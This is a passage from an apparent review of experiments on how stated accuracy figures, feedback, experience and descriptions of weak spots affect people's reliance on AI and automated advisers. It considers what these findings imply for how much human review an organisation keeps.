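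η² is low partly because the experiment collected little data on each person. The percentages above imply that a typical worker initially disagreed with the model in about seven of twenty cases. If she tended to switch 30% of the time, chance alone would typically move her measured switch fraction by 17 percentage points. The stated accuracy may therefore explain more than 6% of the lasting differences between people, although the average change in behaviour would still be about one case in twenty.

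### After people have seen the model's results

The score screen weakened the effect of the stated accuracy but did not remove it. Yin and colleagues then tested whether this depended on how well the model had done. In their second experiment, all 757 people read a figure of either 60% or 90%, and the model got either 55% or 100% of the first twenty cases right. In the third, 1,042 people read 50% or 90%, and the model scored 55%, 80% or 100% before giving everyone the same advice on the last twenty cases.

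| Experiment | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy, first 20 cases | Effect of the figure before the score screen | Effect afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, 60%, 70%, 90%, 95% | 80% | Yes | Yes, but smaller |
| 2, first group | 60%, 90% | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| 2, second group | 60%, 90% | 55% | Yes | None detected |
| 3 | 50%, 90% | 55%, 80%, 100% | – | Yes |

When people saw the model perform poorly, it no longer made a detectable difference whether its stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, but it still made a difference whether the figure was 50% or 90%. Yin and colleagues suspect that the wider gap explains this. In the third experiment, observed accuracy also changed how often people followed the model, whichever figure they had read.

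The second group in experiment 2 had good reason to stop relying on the 90% figure. A model that was 90% accurate on cases like theirs would get 11 or fewer out of 20 right only about six times in 100,000, so the test data must have differed from the cases they saw. A score of 16 out of 20, as in the first experiment, is much weaker evidence, because a model that is 90% accurate will score 16 or lower about 13% of the time. If the test cases and the cases in use are of the same kind, combining 450 right out of 500 in the test with 16 out of 20 in use gives 89.6%, so the twenty cases should hardly change anyone's estimate. People gave their short experience more weight than that. This protects them when the cases in use differ from the test cases, but it can also make them abandon a good system after an unlucky start, as Yin and colleagues warn.

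The screen also showed people their own scores, and this may have mattered more than the gap between the model's stated and observed accuracy. In the first experiment, agreement with the model rose after the screen in all ten groups, including those that had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate and had just seen it score lower. Among people who had read 60%, 146 scored above 60% themselves but below the model's 80%. Their switch fraction rose by 15 percentage points in the group without a bonus and 11 points in the group with one, although they should have trusted the model less if they were comparing themselves with the stated figure. People seem to have compared their own score with the model's observed score. This pattern comes from an exploratory analysis, and it did not hold when the model had a stated accuracy of 90% but scored only 55%. In that case, people who had done worse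 than the model did not follow it significantly more after the screen.

Claims reviewers seldom get such feedback, so they are more like Yin and colleagues' participants during the first twenty cases, when the stated accuracy had its largest effect.

### People who discount a high figure

Yin's participants agreed with a 95% accurate model only 80% of the time, perhaps because they did not grasp what 95% means. A study by He and colleagues explored this possibility by asking 281 people to approve or reject loan applications, using twelve facts about each, such as income and credit history. Participants decided once alone and once with a system's advice. One group saw only the advice, and another also saw that the system was 75% accurate. A third group saw the advice, the accuracy figure and an analogy that described the system as about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the punctuality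 of French trains or the AstraZeneca vaccine against Covid.

Neither the figure nor the analogies changed how often people followed the system. The analogies seem to have made people less accurate, since those who read them were right 48% of the time, compared with 54% for those given the advice alone and 55% for those given the advice and the figure. In a follow-up, 248 people each worked with all three analogies. They knew far more about weather forecasts than about French trains, but this made no detectable difference to how often they followed the system.

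This is consistent with Yin and colleagues, who also found that stating an accuracy of 70% had much the same effect as stating no figure. The experiment by He and colleagues tested only a figure of 75%. They also chose their sample size to detect an effect equivalent to an η² of about 0.06, roughly what Yin and colleagues found with figures ranging from 60% to 95%, so they could easily have missed a smaller effect.

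In two experiments, with 91 and 20 participants, Kamada found that people undervalued high accuracy figures and overvalued low ones. If managers do the same, they will require more checking than a high headline figure justifies and less than a low one calls for. The second sample is too small to be strong evidence on its own, but the pattern fits the modest response to stated accuracies of 90% and 95% in the speed-dating experiments.

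Someone who believes a system is 95% accurate and knows nothing else about a case should accept its advice every time, because each piece of advice is 95% likely to be right. She should overrule it only when she has evidence that the case is an exception, so matching her rate of agreement to the system's accuracy is the wrong standard. People who agree with the system only 80% of the time do seem to distrust it, and they are acting as if they often have such evidence.

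Overconfidence could explain this, and He and colleagues offer it as a plausible reason for their own results. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, measured it more directly. Their 373 participants judged whether statements about events such as car accidents were true, with help from a fictitious lie detector that was either 54% or 89% accurate. Afterwards they compared their own performance with the system's on a scale from 1 (the system is better) to 10 (I am better). Even with the 89% system, the average answer was 5.95, slightly above the midpoint in the participants' own favor, although earlier research had found that untrained people detect lies at about chance level.

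Participants deviated less from the better system, but still enough to lose much of its advantage. The researchers measured performance by the chance that a randomly chosen true statement would get a higher truthfulness rating than a randomly chosen lie. This chance was 0.90 for the better system alone and 0.76 for people using it. With the weak system the two scores were 0.54 and 0.57, a difference that was not statistically significant. The stated and actual accuracy changed together in this experiment, so it cannot show how much of the difference between the systems came from the stated figure. It does show that people can overrule a system too often even when they know it is 89% accurate.

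The wording of the figure may matter too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute described the same error rate to people in a simulated medical task either as the AI's accuracy or as its risk of error. The AI's biases influenced people's decisions less when the risk was emphasised. A claims reviewer might therefore be more careful if told that an AI is "wrong on three claims in every hundred" than if told that it is "97% accurate".

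### How often people follow advice and how well they choose

The agreement and switch fractions count both correct and incorrect advice, so a rise in either could mean better or worse decisions. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) separate how much advice people follow (the quantity of reliance) from whether they follow the right advice (its quality).

They divide decisions into four kinds. A person can follow correct advice, follow wrong advice, overrule correct advice or overrule wrong advice. When there are only two possible answers, the final decision is right if she follows correct advice or overrules wrong advice. The system alone would have been right wherever its advice was correct, whether or not she followed it. Subtracting one from the other gives

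final accuracy − system accuracy = share of wrong advice overruled − share of correct advice overruled,

with both shares taken out of all decisions. Review improves on the system only if the reviewer overrules more wrong answers than right ones.

He and colleagues' loan experiment shows why the distinction matters. The system was right on seven of the ten cases and participants were right 52% of the time on average. Their errors divided almost equally between following wrong advice and overruling correct advice. These three facts are enough to fill in all four kinds of decision:

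| Out of 100 decisions | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant followed the advice | 46 | 24 |
| Participant overruled the advice | 24 | 6 |

Participants overruled 30 answers, only six of which were wrong. The formula gives 6 − 24 = −18 points, which lowers the system's accuracy from 70% to 52%.

The participants followed 70% of the system's answers. Following 70% of the advice from a system that is right 70% of the time could produce an accuracy anywhere between 40% and 100%, and choosing at random which answers to follow would produce 58%. The participants did worse than that because they followed about four-fifths of the wrong advice and only two-thirds of the correct advice.

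This may be because the task was hard. In a pilot study, 20 people without advice were right only 43% of the time. Wrong advice would therefore have matched people's first answers more often than correct advice did, and people would have resisted it less. Much of this apparent reliance could be coincidence between the advice and the answers people already had.

He and colleagues describe their participants as relying too little on the system, and following all of its advice would have raised their accuracy from 52% to 70%. However, about half of their errors came from following the system when it was wrong. Telling them to trust it more would have fixed some errors and added others, and they would still have been poor at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

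The result also affects how many reviewers an office should keep. These participants caught six errors in 30, or 20%, while the earlier claims example assumed reviewers would catch 80%. With a 20% catch rate, the example's $4 check breaks even at an error rate of 20% instead of 5%, even before counting the correct decisions that reviewers change to wrong ones. Trained claims staff should do better than online volunteers working with unfamiliar loan data. But if an office responds to doubts about its headline figure by hiring people who can't recognise errors, it will spend more and get worse decisions.

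In the first speed-dating experiment, stated accuracies of 90% and 95% overstated the model's performance on the first twenty cases, but the extra reliance they produced was probably an improvement. Only 68 of the 1,994 workers (3.4%) scored at least as well as the model on those cases. When two parties answer the same yes-or-no questions, the one with the higher score must have been right in more than half of their disagreements. For example, if a worker is right 60% of the time, the model is right 80% of the time and they disagree in 40% of cases, the model is right in three-quarters of the disagreements. The model outscored the other 96.6% of workers, so switching to its answer was more likely to correct a mistake than to cause one.

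The danger is clearer in the second experiment, among people whose model scored 55%, little better than chance. Before they saw that score, those who had read that the model was 90% accurate followed its advice significantly more than those who had read 60%. Following a system more because of a higher headline figure can therefore help or harm, depending on how good the system is compared with the person using it.

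*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomised experiment on three measures to make people more cautious about AI advice, including a permanent disclaimer about relying on it. In the experiment, 400 people did logic and estimation tasks with advice from a language model, an AI system that generates text. Each measure reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but the measures generally did not make people better at choosing which advice to follow. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the advice badly.

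### Advice from language models

The speed-dating and loan systems gave one of two answers. A language model can also argue for its answer and reply to objections, which might help a user judge its competence or might simply persuade her. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most earlier research on reliance used older kinds of AI, such as specialised classifiers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that no studies of persuasion by language models had systematically varied the system's stated or observed accuracy.

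Their four experiments vary observed accuracy. In the first, 123 students answered 30 difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the student, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong in the first four conversations. The fifth conversation tested how much the student still trusted it. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

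Across the experiments, people who got this feedback went along with consistently helpful models 67% of the time and consistently unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, five conversations were not enough for people to tell from a model's arguments alone that it was unhelpful. They accepted 48% of the answers from a model that had always been wrong and 38% from one that had always been right.

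Jones and colleagues also found that people tended to start with high trust and lower it only when they saw errors. If so, a high headline figure for a language model may add little to what users already assume, while a low figure may correct their assumptions more. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) supports this with an experiment in which people used AI advice to spot lies in game show transcripts. When the adviser was poor and people weren't told how good it was, they did worse than they would have done alone. Their performance recovered when the researchers revealed how effective the adviser was. A good adviser helped them whether or not they knew its quality.

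If the same pattern held in a claims office, a true but low accuracy figure would be more valuable there than a true and high one. However, telling people that an adviser is weak differs from showing them 90% instead of 60% beside identical advice. A direct counterpart to Yin and colleagues' experiment would keep a language model's conversations the same and change only the accuracy figure shown to users.

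### Following advice and cutting review

Yin and colleagues' experiments show that the stated accuracy can change people's behaviour when nothing else about the system differs. But they cannot show that people check less, because participants had to look at every case and commit to an answer before seeing the model's.

Many workplaces show reviewers the system's output first. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may anchor on an answer they have already given, so experiments that ask for one before showing the system's output could understate how much people rely on a system at work. A claims reviewer who opens a file already marked "approve" has no earlier answer to anchor on, and she may never form her own.

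Experiments usually exclude careless participants, which also removes some of the behaviour relevant to decisions about human review. The study by He and colleagues excluded 33 of its 316 recruits for finishing in under seven minutes. Loconte and colleagues excluded 52 of their 493 because, after the task, they could not identify the system's accuracy from six options. These rules make sense for a study of how people use information they have read, but someone who rushes through the cases or forgets the accuracy figure may resemble the reviewer an employer worries about.

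Yin and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for experts or for high-stakes decisions. Their largest bonus was $4, so their finding that money made no difference is weak evidence about how people behave when their jobs depend on the outcome. Dell'Acqua's field experiment, in which recruiters were told that the AI was 75% or 85% accurate, is closer to paid review. Other researchers tell people how a system's reliability varies with conditions, which is closer to the breakdown a manager needs.

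No participant in either kind of experiment has to set a staffing level. To test that decision, a researcher could show participants a headline figure but no cases, then charge them for each case they chose to have checked and for any errors that remained. The researcher could use the break-even rule to calculate the right number of checks for each participant and see whether a higher figure led people to buy too few.

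## Studies of professionals who check an automated system

Most participants in the speed-dating and loan experiments had no training in the decisions they were making. Professionals might give a system's stated accuracy less weight because they trust their own skill, or more weight because they want to finish the work.

### Recruiters with a better or a worse system

Dell'Acqua tested his model on 181 working recruiters, hired through an online freelance platform at their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average. Each had an hour to review 44 applications for a software engineering job and choose whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. Accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20.

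The applications described real people who had taken a mathematics test in an international survey of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answer for each. Recruiters saw a name and had to click buttons to reveal details such as education, so he could count their clicks as well as time them.

Dell'Acqua assigned the recruiters at random to four groups. One group worked without AI. Two groups received recommendations from real algorithms, one right in about 75% of cases and the other in about 85%, and each group read its algorithm's accuracy figure. The fourth group received the correct answers, presented as recommendations from a tool that was right more than 99% of the time. Everyone judged four applications alone and eight more under their group's conditions, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, which had no feedback.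 They exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, though Dell'Acqua reports that including them gives consistent results.

The table adds the estimated effect of each system to the average for recruiters without AI.

| | No AI | 75% system | 85% system | Perfect system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
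| Decisions that matched the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score from 1 to 10, including confidence | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the 75% system spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% system, far more than chance would explain. The number of clicks hardly differed, so they seem to have spent the extra time on much the same information.

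Dell’Acqua calls the effect of a good system "falling asleep at the wheel", but recruiters with the 85% system spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, with no detectable time saving. The same was true of recruiters who had read that their system was almost never wrong. The weaker system made recruiters slower.

The evidence that the better system led to worse decisions is much weaker. The two groups' shares of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, and a gap at least that large would arise about half the time if the systems had the same effect (a p-value of about 0.5). The groups differed by an amount near the usual threshold for statistical significance only on the score that includes confidence, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the adjustments. Dell'Acqua had registered both measures in advance.

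That score can rise when people become more confident, even if their judgment doesn't improve. A right decision earns 6 to 10 points and a wrong one earns 5 to 1, and greater confidence moves the score further from the middle in both cases. If someone who is right 75% of the time becomes one step more confident about every decision, she gains a point on three-quarters of them and loses one on the rest, so her average rises by half a point. The gap between the two groups was 0.21 points, which a rise in confidence of less than half a step could have produced on its own.

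At $40 an hour, the extra time costs about $13 per 100 applications. If the one-point gain in correct decisions was real, that money buys one more correct decision. By the break-even rule, this is worth paying only if a wrong decision costs more than $13. In hiring it probably does, but the gain is uncertain.

Dell'Acqua also estimated whether following advice more often harmed decisions, by comparing the two randomly assigned groups. He estimated that it reduced correct decisions by four percentage points, but the standard error was eight points, so the result is also consistent with no effect or a gain. The method assumes that the assigned system affected accuracy only by changing how often people followed its advice, although the systems also gave different advice.

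### Collins's objections

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85% system would have done better without the recruiters, who lowered its accuracy to 74%. The recruiters with the 75% system did not improve its accuracy. Collins concludes that people should be removed from simple prediction tasks like this one. The recruiters who received the correct answers reduced accuracy even more. They overruled about one in seven and ended up with 84.8%, roughly what the 85% system would have achieved alone.

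The agreement rates can be used to estimate how these errors arose, by dividing the cases as before according to whether the advice was correct and whether it was followed. The counts are approximate because they are calculated from Dell'Acqua's adjusted averages.

| Out of 100 applications | 85% system | 75% system |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67 | 52 |
| Overruled correct advice | 18 | 23 |
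| Followed wrong advice | 7 | 1 |
| Overruled wrong advice | 8 | 24 |

Recruiters with the 85%-accurate system caught about half of its errors, but they also changed more than a fifth of its correct answers. If those rates held, their review would improve accuracy only on applications where the system was wrong more than about 29% of the time, even if their time cost nothing.

The figures for the 75% system are harder to believe. They imply that recruiters who were right 72% of the time unaided caught about 95% of its errors. If the recruiters had ignored the advice and made mistakes unrelated to the system's, they would have agreed with it about 61% of the time, but they agreed only 53% of the time. The system may have been less accurate than 75% on the 32 applications that counted, or its mistakes may have fallen on candidates whom people found easy to judge. The low agreement rate is therefore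 weak evidence that alert recruiters were spotting bad advice.

Collins's other main objection is that the instructions described the two systems in different words as well as different percentages. Recruiters were told that the 85% system had performed "very well", made "a few" mistakes and given correct recommendations in the "vast majority" of cases, while the 75% system had performed "well", made "some" mistakes and given correct recommendations in the "large majority". The wording could have changed the recruiters' behaviour even if the percentages did not. Collins suspects that the percentages had no effect, because people tend not to react differently to numbers in that range, and he would like to see a replication that mixes the words and figures. The speed-dating experiment found a difference between 70% and 90%, but it did not test 75% against 85%.

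The systems also differed in quality, and recruiters might have worked out for themselves which kind they had. But the practice round would have been a poor guide, because in eight randomly chosen cases a 75% system does at least as well as an 85% system about 42% of the time. This makes it more likely that the description caused some of the extra time, though it remains unclear whether the number or the adjectives had this effect.

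Collins is more optimistic that the result on time would replicate than the result on accuracy, and the tables support this view. Some retellings overstate the results. For example, Collins quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. In the tables, recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those with none, though the difference could be due to chance.

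### One aid with two descriptions

An experimenter can separate the effect of a system's description from the effect of its quality by giving everyone the same output. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, did this with 70 trainees in NDT, which is the inspection of materials for defects without damaging them. The trainees checked reports on scans of welds, as part of a project on the disposal of spent nuclear fuel. They believed an automated aid had found and measured the defects.

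Half of them read that the aid's results had been "almost always correct" and half that they were "not always correct". Neither group saw a percentage, and both read that an inspector had to check the results. Bertović had prepared the aid's reports herself. The scans contained 36 signs of defects. The reports missed three, gave the wrong size for two, and listed two defects that did not exist. Including the two nonexistent defects, 31 of 38 items were right, or 82%, so "almost always correct" overstated the reports' accuracy.

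The description made no significant difference to how the trainees rated the aid's performance or their own. Twelve trainees who had read the favourable description rated the aid above themselves, compared with seven who had read the other one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bertović inferred that the description would not have changed how people used the aid, and did not compare how much the two groups checked it. The result is weaker than it first appears, because people can rate two systems the same and still check one of them less, and a study with groups of about 34 would often miss an effect that was not fairly large.

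The trainees may have discounted the description because the aid soon made a mistake. Its first error came within the first two of seven images, and almost 80% of trainees had caught an error within the first third of the task. Those who caught one early went on to accept 2.9 of the seven errors on average, compared with 4.1 for those who caught one later. Seeing an error may have made people more careful, as the score screen did in the speed-dating experiments, but careful people would also have found the first error sooner.

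Bertović had seen something similar in an earlier experiment, in which 55 people, mostly trainees, checked reports that supposedly came from another human inspector. Some read that he had years of experience, but this did not significantly change how they rated his work, which contained 13 errors. They found most of the defects he had missed, and on average they rated their own work above his.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Bertović describes an experiment by Conte and Jacobs in which students checked transcripts for errors, some alone and some as one of several checkers. Students made more errors when they believed they were working with a reliable partner or system. A reputation for reliability may matter most when checkers see no early reason to doubt it. This is usually the case with an accurate AI system, because its errors are too rare for most reviewers to see one soon.

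The trainees checked the aid unevenly, whatever they had read about it. In screen recordings of 44 of them, 57% zoomed in on every defect and 39% measured every one, although the procedure required both. On average they accepted 3.8 of the seven errors, and those who accepted more of the aid's misses had zoomed and measured less. Of the 68 trainees in the final analysis, 52 also changed at least one correct result.

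The effect of their review depended on the kind of error. The reviewers raised the share of defects found from 91% to 94% but lowered the share sized correctly from 94% to 86%. A manager with a breakdown like this could ask reviewers to look for missed defects and leave the system's measurements unchanged.

Trainees who scored low on risk-taking accepted more of the aid's bad advice. They accepted an average of 2.4 of its four sizing errors and false alarms, while the others accepted 1.7. A cautious employee may feel that overruling a machine is riskier than accepting its advice.

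### Cancers that the computer did not mark

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a mammogram that may show cancer. Radiologists who use it face a milder form of the claims office's problem with unflagged fraud. They still see the whole image, but the marks can affect where they look and how closely.

*The message matters* summarises research that found readers miss fewer cancers when the software marks them correctly. If the software fails to mark a cancer, or marks the wrong place, readers miss more than they would without it. Wrong marks also lead readers to recall more healthy women for further tests.

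Alberdi, Povyakalo, Strigini and Ayton at City University London did some of the early work on this. In their 2004 study, as Bertović describes it, readers using computer-aided detection (CAD) that had failed to mark a cancer made more errors of omission than readers working without it. The researchers thought readers were paying less attention to mammograms without marks. This matters to a manager who cuts review because a system performs well, since the reviewer was there to catch what the system missed.

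The study did not measure how often this happens in a clinic. Alberdi and colleagues warned that such experiments include far more cancers than readers normally see, and that readers cannot consult other information or discuss a case as they would at work. The software's overall effect depends on how many cancers it marks. Suppose readers find 80 of 100 cancers without help, and with the software find 85% of the cancers it marks but only 50% of those it leaves unmarked. They will find 81 or 82 cancers if it marks 90 of the 100, but only 78 if it marks 80.

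An average can also conceal differences between readers. The City University group found that the software had almost no effect on average, but helped some readers and hindered others. If an aid raised detection by two percentage points for forty readers and lowered it by eight for ten, the average change would be zero. A hospital that saw only the average might decide that the aid made no difference and fail to consider which readers should use it.

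In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, radiologists estimated the probability of cancer after seeing the result from cancer-detection software and the software's false alarm rate, which is the share of healthy mammograms it flags. They took the rate into account when the software indicated cancer, but not when it indicated none.

This is close to what they should do. Suppose 1% of women have cancer and the software flags 90% of cancers. If its false alarm rate is 5%, a flagged woman has a 15% chance of having cancer, and if the rate is 20%, her chance is 4%. For a woman it doesn't flag, the chance is about 0.1% in both cases. Her risk depends much more on the share of cancers the software misses. If that share rose from 10% to 30%, her risk would roughly triple, but the software's overall accuracy would fall by only 0.2 percentage points, because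 only one woman in a hundred has cancer.

### Pathologists who gave up a right answer

An automated system has most clearly misled an expert when she abandons a correct judgment after seeing its wrong advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, looked for such cases among 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of twenty tissue images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates in front of them. In both rounds, half the images had a ten-second time limit each.

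The AI system was real rather than simulated, and it was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others. The experts still gave its figure almost as much weight as their own first estimate (0.44 versus 0.55 in a statistical model of their final answers).

The AI system improved the experts' estimates on average. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. The estimates are also used to decide whether a sample is suitable for one kind of genetic test, which requires at least 25% tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, experts moved their estimate across that threshold to the side the AI system was on. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and created one in 38, so for this decision the changes did slightly more harm than good.

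Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. They note that an earlier review found rates between 6% and 11% in other medical fields. The 7% is low partly because the 560 include many estimates in which the expert could not have given up a right answer for wrong advice, either because she was already wrong or because the AI system was right. Among the remaining estimates, the rate must be higher than 7%.

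Some of the 38 cases may have had nothing to do with the AI system, though. Estimates of this kind vary a good deal, and an expert who looks at a borderline image again two weeks later may give a different answer even without advice. No group made the second set of estimates without AI, so the experiment can't separate the AI's influence from ordinary inconsistency or practice.

There were 19 of these reversals both with and without the time limit. The errors in the reversed cases were larger with the limit, averaging 28 percentage points compared with 19 without it. The experts also moved closer to the AI system's figure when they were short of time. These results are relevant to staffing because a smaller team usually has less time for each case. However, the experts faced a countdown on single images, which differs from working through a long queue.

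Rosbach and colleagues found that wrong advice from an automated system can sway experienced specialists. They did not vary what the specialists read about the system's accuracy, so their experiment does not show whether a high headline figure makes this more likely.

### Whether experience helps

Pathologists with over 15 years' experience relied on the AI system less than those with under five. The difference was about 0.18 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the system) to 1 (adopting its figure), after allowing for differences in confidence. Pathologists who felt surer of their unaided estimates also relied on it slightly less.

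Whether this independence is useful depends on the system. Dell'Acqua reports that experienced recruiters gained more than less experienced ones from the 75% system, but less from the perfect one. With the 75% system, experienced recruiters were right 3.1 percentage points more often than similar recruiters without AI, while less experienced recruiters gained only 0.4 points. With the perfect system, experienced recruiters gained 10.9 points and less experienced ones 16.8. The pattern is plausible, but judging by the standard errors in his tables, neither difference between the experience groups is clearly beyond chance.

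Bertović cites work by Mosier and colleagues in which more experienced professional pilots were less likely to notice what an automated system had missed. An organisation therefore can't assume that senior reviewers will make up for a misleading accuracy figure. It would have to test them by adding known errors to the work they review and counting how many they catch.

Experiments on professionals could understate how much they rely on automated systems in everyday work, because people who know that someone is measuring their checking may check harder than usual. Bertović describes a study by Gaal and colleagues in which highly experienced inspectors spent hours on an area that they would normally have finished much sooner. They said they feared their superiors would judge the results. Once the researchers convinced them that the results were anonymous, they worked much as they did on the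 job.

### Who decides how much to check

In all of these studies, the researcher chose which cases people saw. There is no known experiment, in auditing, quality control or any other field, in which a manager or auditor reads an automated system's performance figure and then decides how much checking the system needs.

Bertović's dissertation contains indirect evidence on the people who plan inspections. Before her experiments, she ran a risk assessment in which participants identified what could go wrong in several inspection methods and judged how serious it would be. They thought the method with an automated aid had a lower risk of human failure, which she attributes to their belief that the aid was highly reliable. Someone who holds that belief might well see less need for a second inspector. But the assessment did not vary the aid's reliability or ask anyone to set a level of checking,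 and an aid may really reduce the risk.

Practitioners also told her how second checks came about. The Swedish nuclear industry had no official requirement for them, but an inspector typically asked a colleague for help when he needed advice or when a failure would have serious consequences. The second reason resembles the break-even rule, in which greater harm justifies more checking. Practitioners at industrial firms said that a supervisor or an inspector from the authorities would usually go to the site if the first inspector had found a defect. Most of the time, the supervisor checked only the report sheet, which would not show a defect that the first inspector had missed.

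## Experiments that tell people where the system fails

An operator who knows that an automated system is unreliable in one situation can watch it closely then and do other work the rest of the time. A single reliability figure doesn't show when to watch closely. About twenty years before similar experiments with machine learning, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, tested whether operators use knowledge of where a system is unreliable.

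### Operators who know when to expect a failure

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, told operators how the reliability of their automation depended on context. In situations where people usually detect failures poorly, those operators detected significantly more failures than people in previous experiments who received no information about reliability.

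The results were compared with those of previous experiments, and no group worked under the same conditions without the information, so differences between the experiments could account for some of the improvement. Operators who read about failures may also have watched the system more closely all the time, in which case a general warning would have worked just as well.

Bowden and colleagues (2021) came closer to isolating the effect of expectations. They told participants doing a simulated air traffic control task to expect either constant or varying reliability from the automation, which then failed only once. Participants detected the failure better when it came in a period for which they expected low reliability. The participants had seen no earlier failures, so the difference must have come from what they were told to expect.

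In the same experiment, people missed the failure more often when they expected high reliability, so a breakdown of where the system fails that draws attention to one place may draw it away from another. That shift is worthwhile only if the breakdown is right.

### Short descriptions of a model's weak spots

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, ran the same experiment with three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, they divided 75 online workers at random into three groups. One group worked without AI. Another got advice from an AI system and read that it was 90% accurate. The third got the same advice and accuracy figure, plus a short description whenever a case was of a type the system handled badly. For a review with many exclamation marks, for example, the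 description gave the system's accuracy on such reviews.

The system was simulated, so the researchers could choose which cases it got wrong. Each person judged 30 cases. The system was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, 2 of 5 in one weak group and 1 of 5 in the other, or 22 of 30 (73%) overall. With these error rates, a system would score 90% if about one case in 13 came from the weak groups, but in the experiment one in three did. The headline figure therefore overstated the system's accuracy on the cases people judged, and only the third group of participants had any written indication of this.

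| Task | Where the system was weak | Accuracy with figure and descriptions, compared with no AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | 6 to 22 points higher |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | 0 to 16 points higher |

The results for woodpeckers are the clearest evidence that descriptions help people catch errors. People who saw only the 90% figure identified woodpeckers less accurately than people with no AI, so the wrong advice had misled them. People who also saw the descriptions did significantly better than those who saw only the figure. Such a description named two species that the system often confused, so readers learned both that the advice might be wrong and what the right answer probably was.

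In the other weak groups, the descriptions made no detectable difference. People labelling satellite images were right about 90% of the time unaided and noticed the system's mistakes without help. People judging hotel reviews could read that the system was probably wrong, but Cabrera and colleagues suspect they didn't know whether to override it.

On average, people with the descriptions scored below the system's own 73%, though they could have beaten it without reading the reviews. When there are only two possible answers, a system that is right 20% of the time is as useful as one that is right 80% of the time, because you can take the opposite answer. Someone who reversed the system's advice whenever a description appeared, and followed it otherwise, would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right, or 87%.

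Most of the gain on hotel reviews came from the ordinary cases, where the system was nearly always right. Cabrera and colleagues think describing the system's failures made it seem more dependable elsewhere, so people followed it more. Based on the midpoints of their intervals, people with the descriptions gained about 20 points over working without AI, while people with only the headline figure gained 13 or 14. However, they report no significant difference between those two groups on the ordinary reviews. In the satellite task, the corresponding gains were about five and four points.

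This second route depends on having a complete list of weak spots. In the experiment, cases without a description were safe, with one error in twenty. A real developer might discover two weak groups and miss a third. People who take the absence of a description as reassurance could then check the third group less than they would have with no breakdown. The experiment did not include an undescribed weak group, so it doesn't show how large this effect would be.

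The descriptions also appeared beside the cases they applied to. A claims manager, by contrast, might read a breakdown once, in a supplier's report, and her reviewers might never see it. Reviewers would also need to recognise the cases the system handles badly, which is easy when those cases contain exclamation marks but harder when they fall into a category such as "complex claims".

People may need time to learn to use the descriptions, even when they are on screen. In an exploratory analysis, the accuracy of people with descriptions rose by about 0.6 percentage points per review, or about 18 points over the task. They had started at about the same level as people with only the 90% figure. They didn't rate the system as more trustworthy or helpful than the other group did, so a survey of users might have missed any effect of the descriptions.

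### Warnings about errors in general

People may not need a breakdown of where a system fails if a general warning is enough to make them notice its mistakes. Vicente and Matute tested how people respond when they read how often an AI system errs, or only that it can err, without reading where it does.

In the first experiment, 175 students judged whether images of fictitious tissue showed more dark or light cells. An AI system labelled each of the sixty samples and got ten wrong, all of which had 40% dark cells and 60% light. Students who had read that 20% of the AI's advice was wrong misclassified these ten samples 13% of the time, compared with 20% for those who had read that 80% was correct and 29% for those who had read neither statement.

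The difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant, so it only weakly supports describing a system by its error rate rather than its accuracy. The only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the uninformed group, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted work. By then the uninformed students had begun to follow the bad advice more often, while the others had stayed cautious.

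The uninformed students accepted the system's errors even though they had the most accurate idea of its overall performance. Afterwards they estimated that 22% of its advice had been wrong, when the true figure was 17%. The students who had read that 20% was wrong guessed 27%, and those who had read that 80% was correct guessed 35%.

In a second experiment with 198 people, half read a sentence saying that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. This group misclassified about 17% of the samples on which the system was wrong, compared with about 30% for people who hadn't read the warning. The warning did not noticeably harm performance on the other samples. After the AI was switched off, the warned group still did better, misclassifying about one in seven of the samples that the system used to get wrong, while the unwarned group misclassified more than a quarter.

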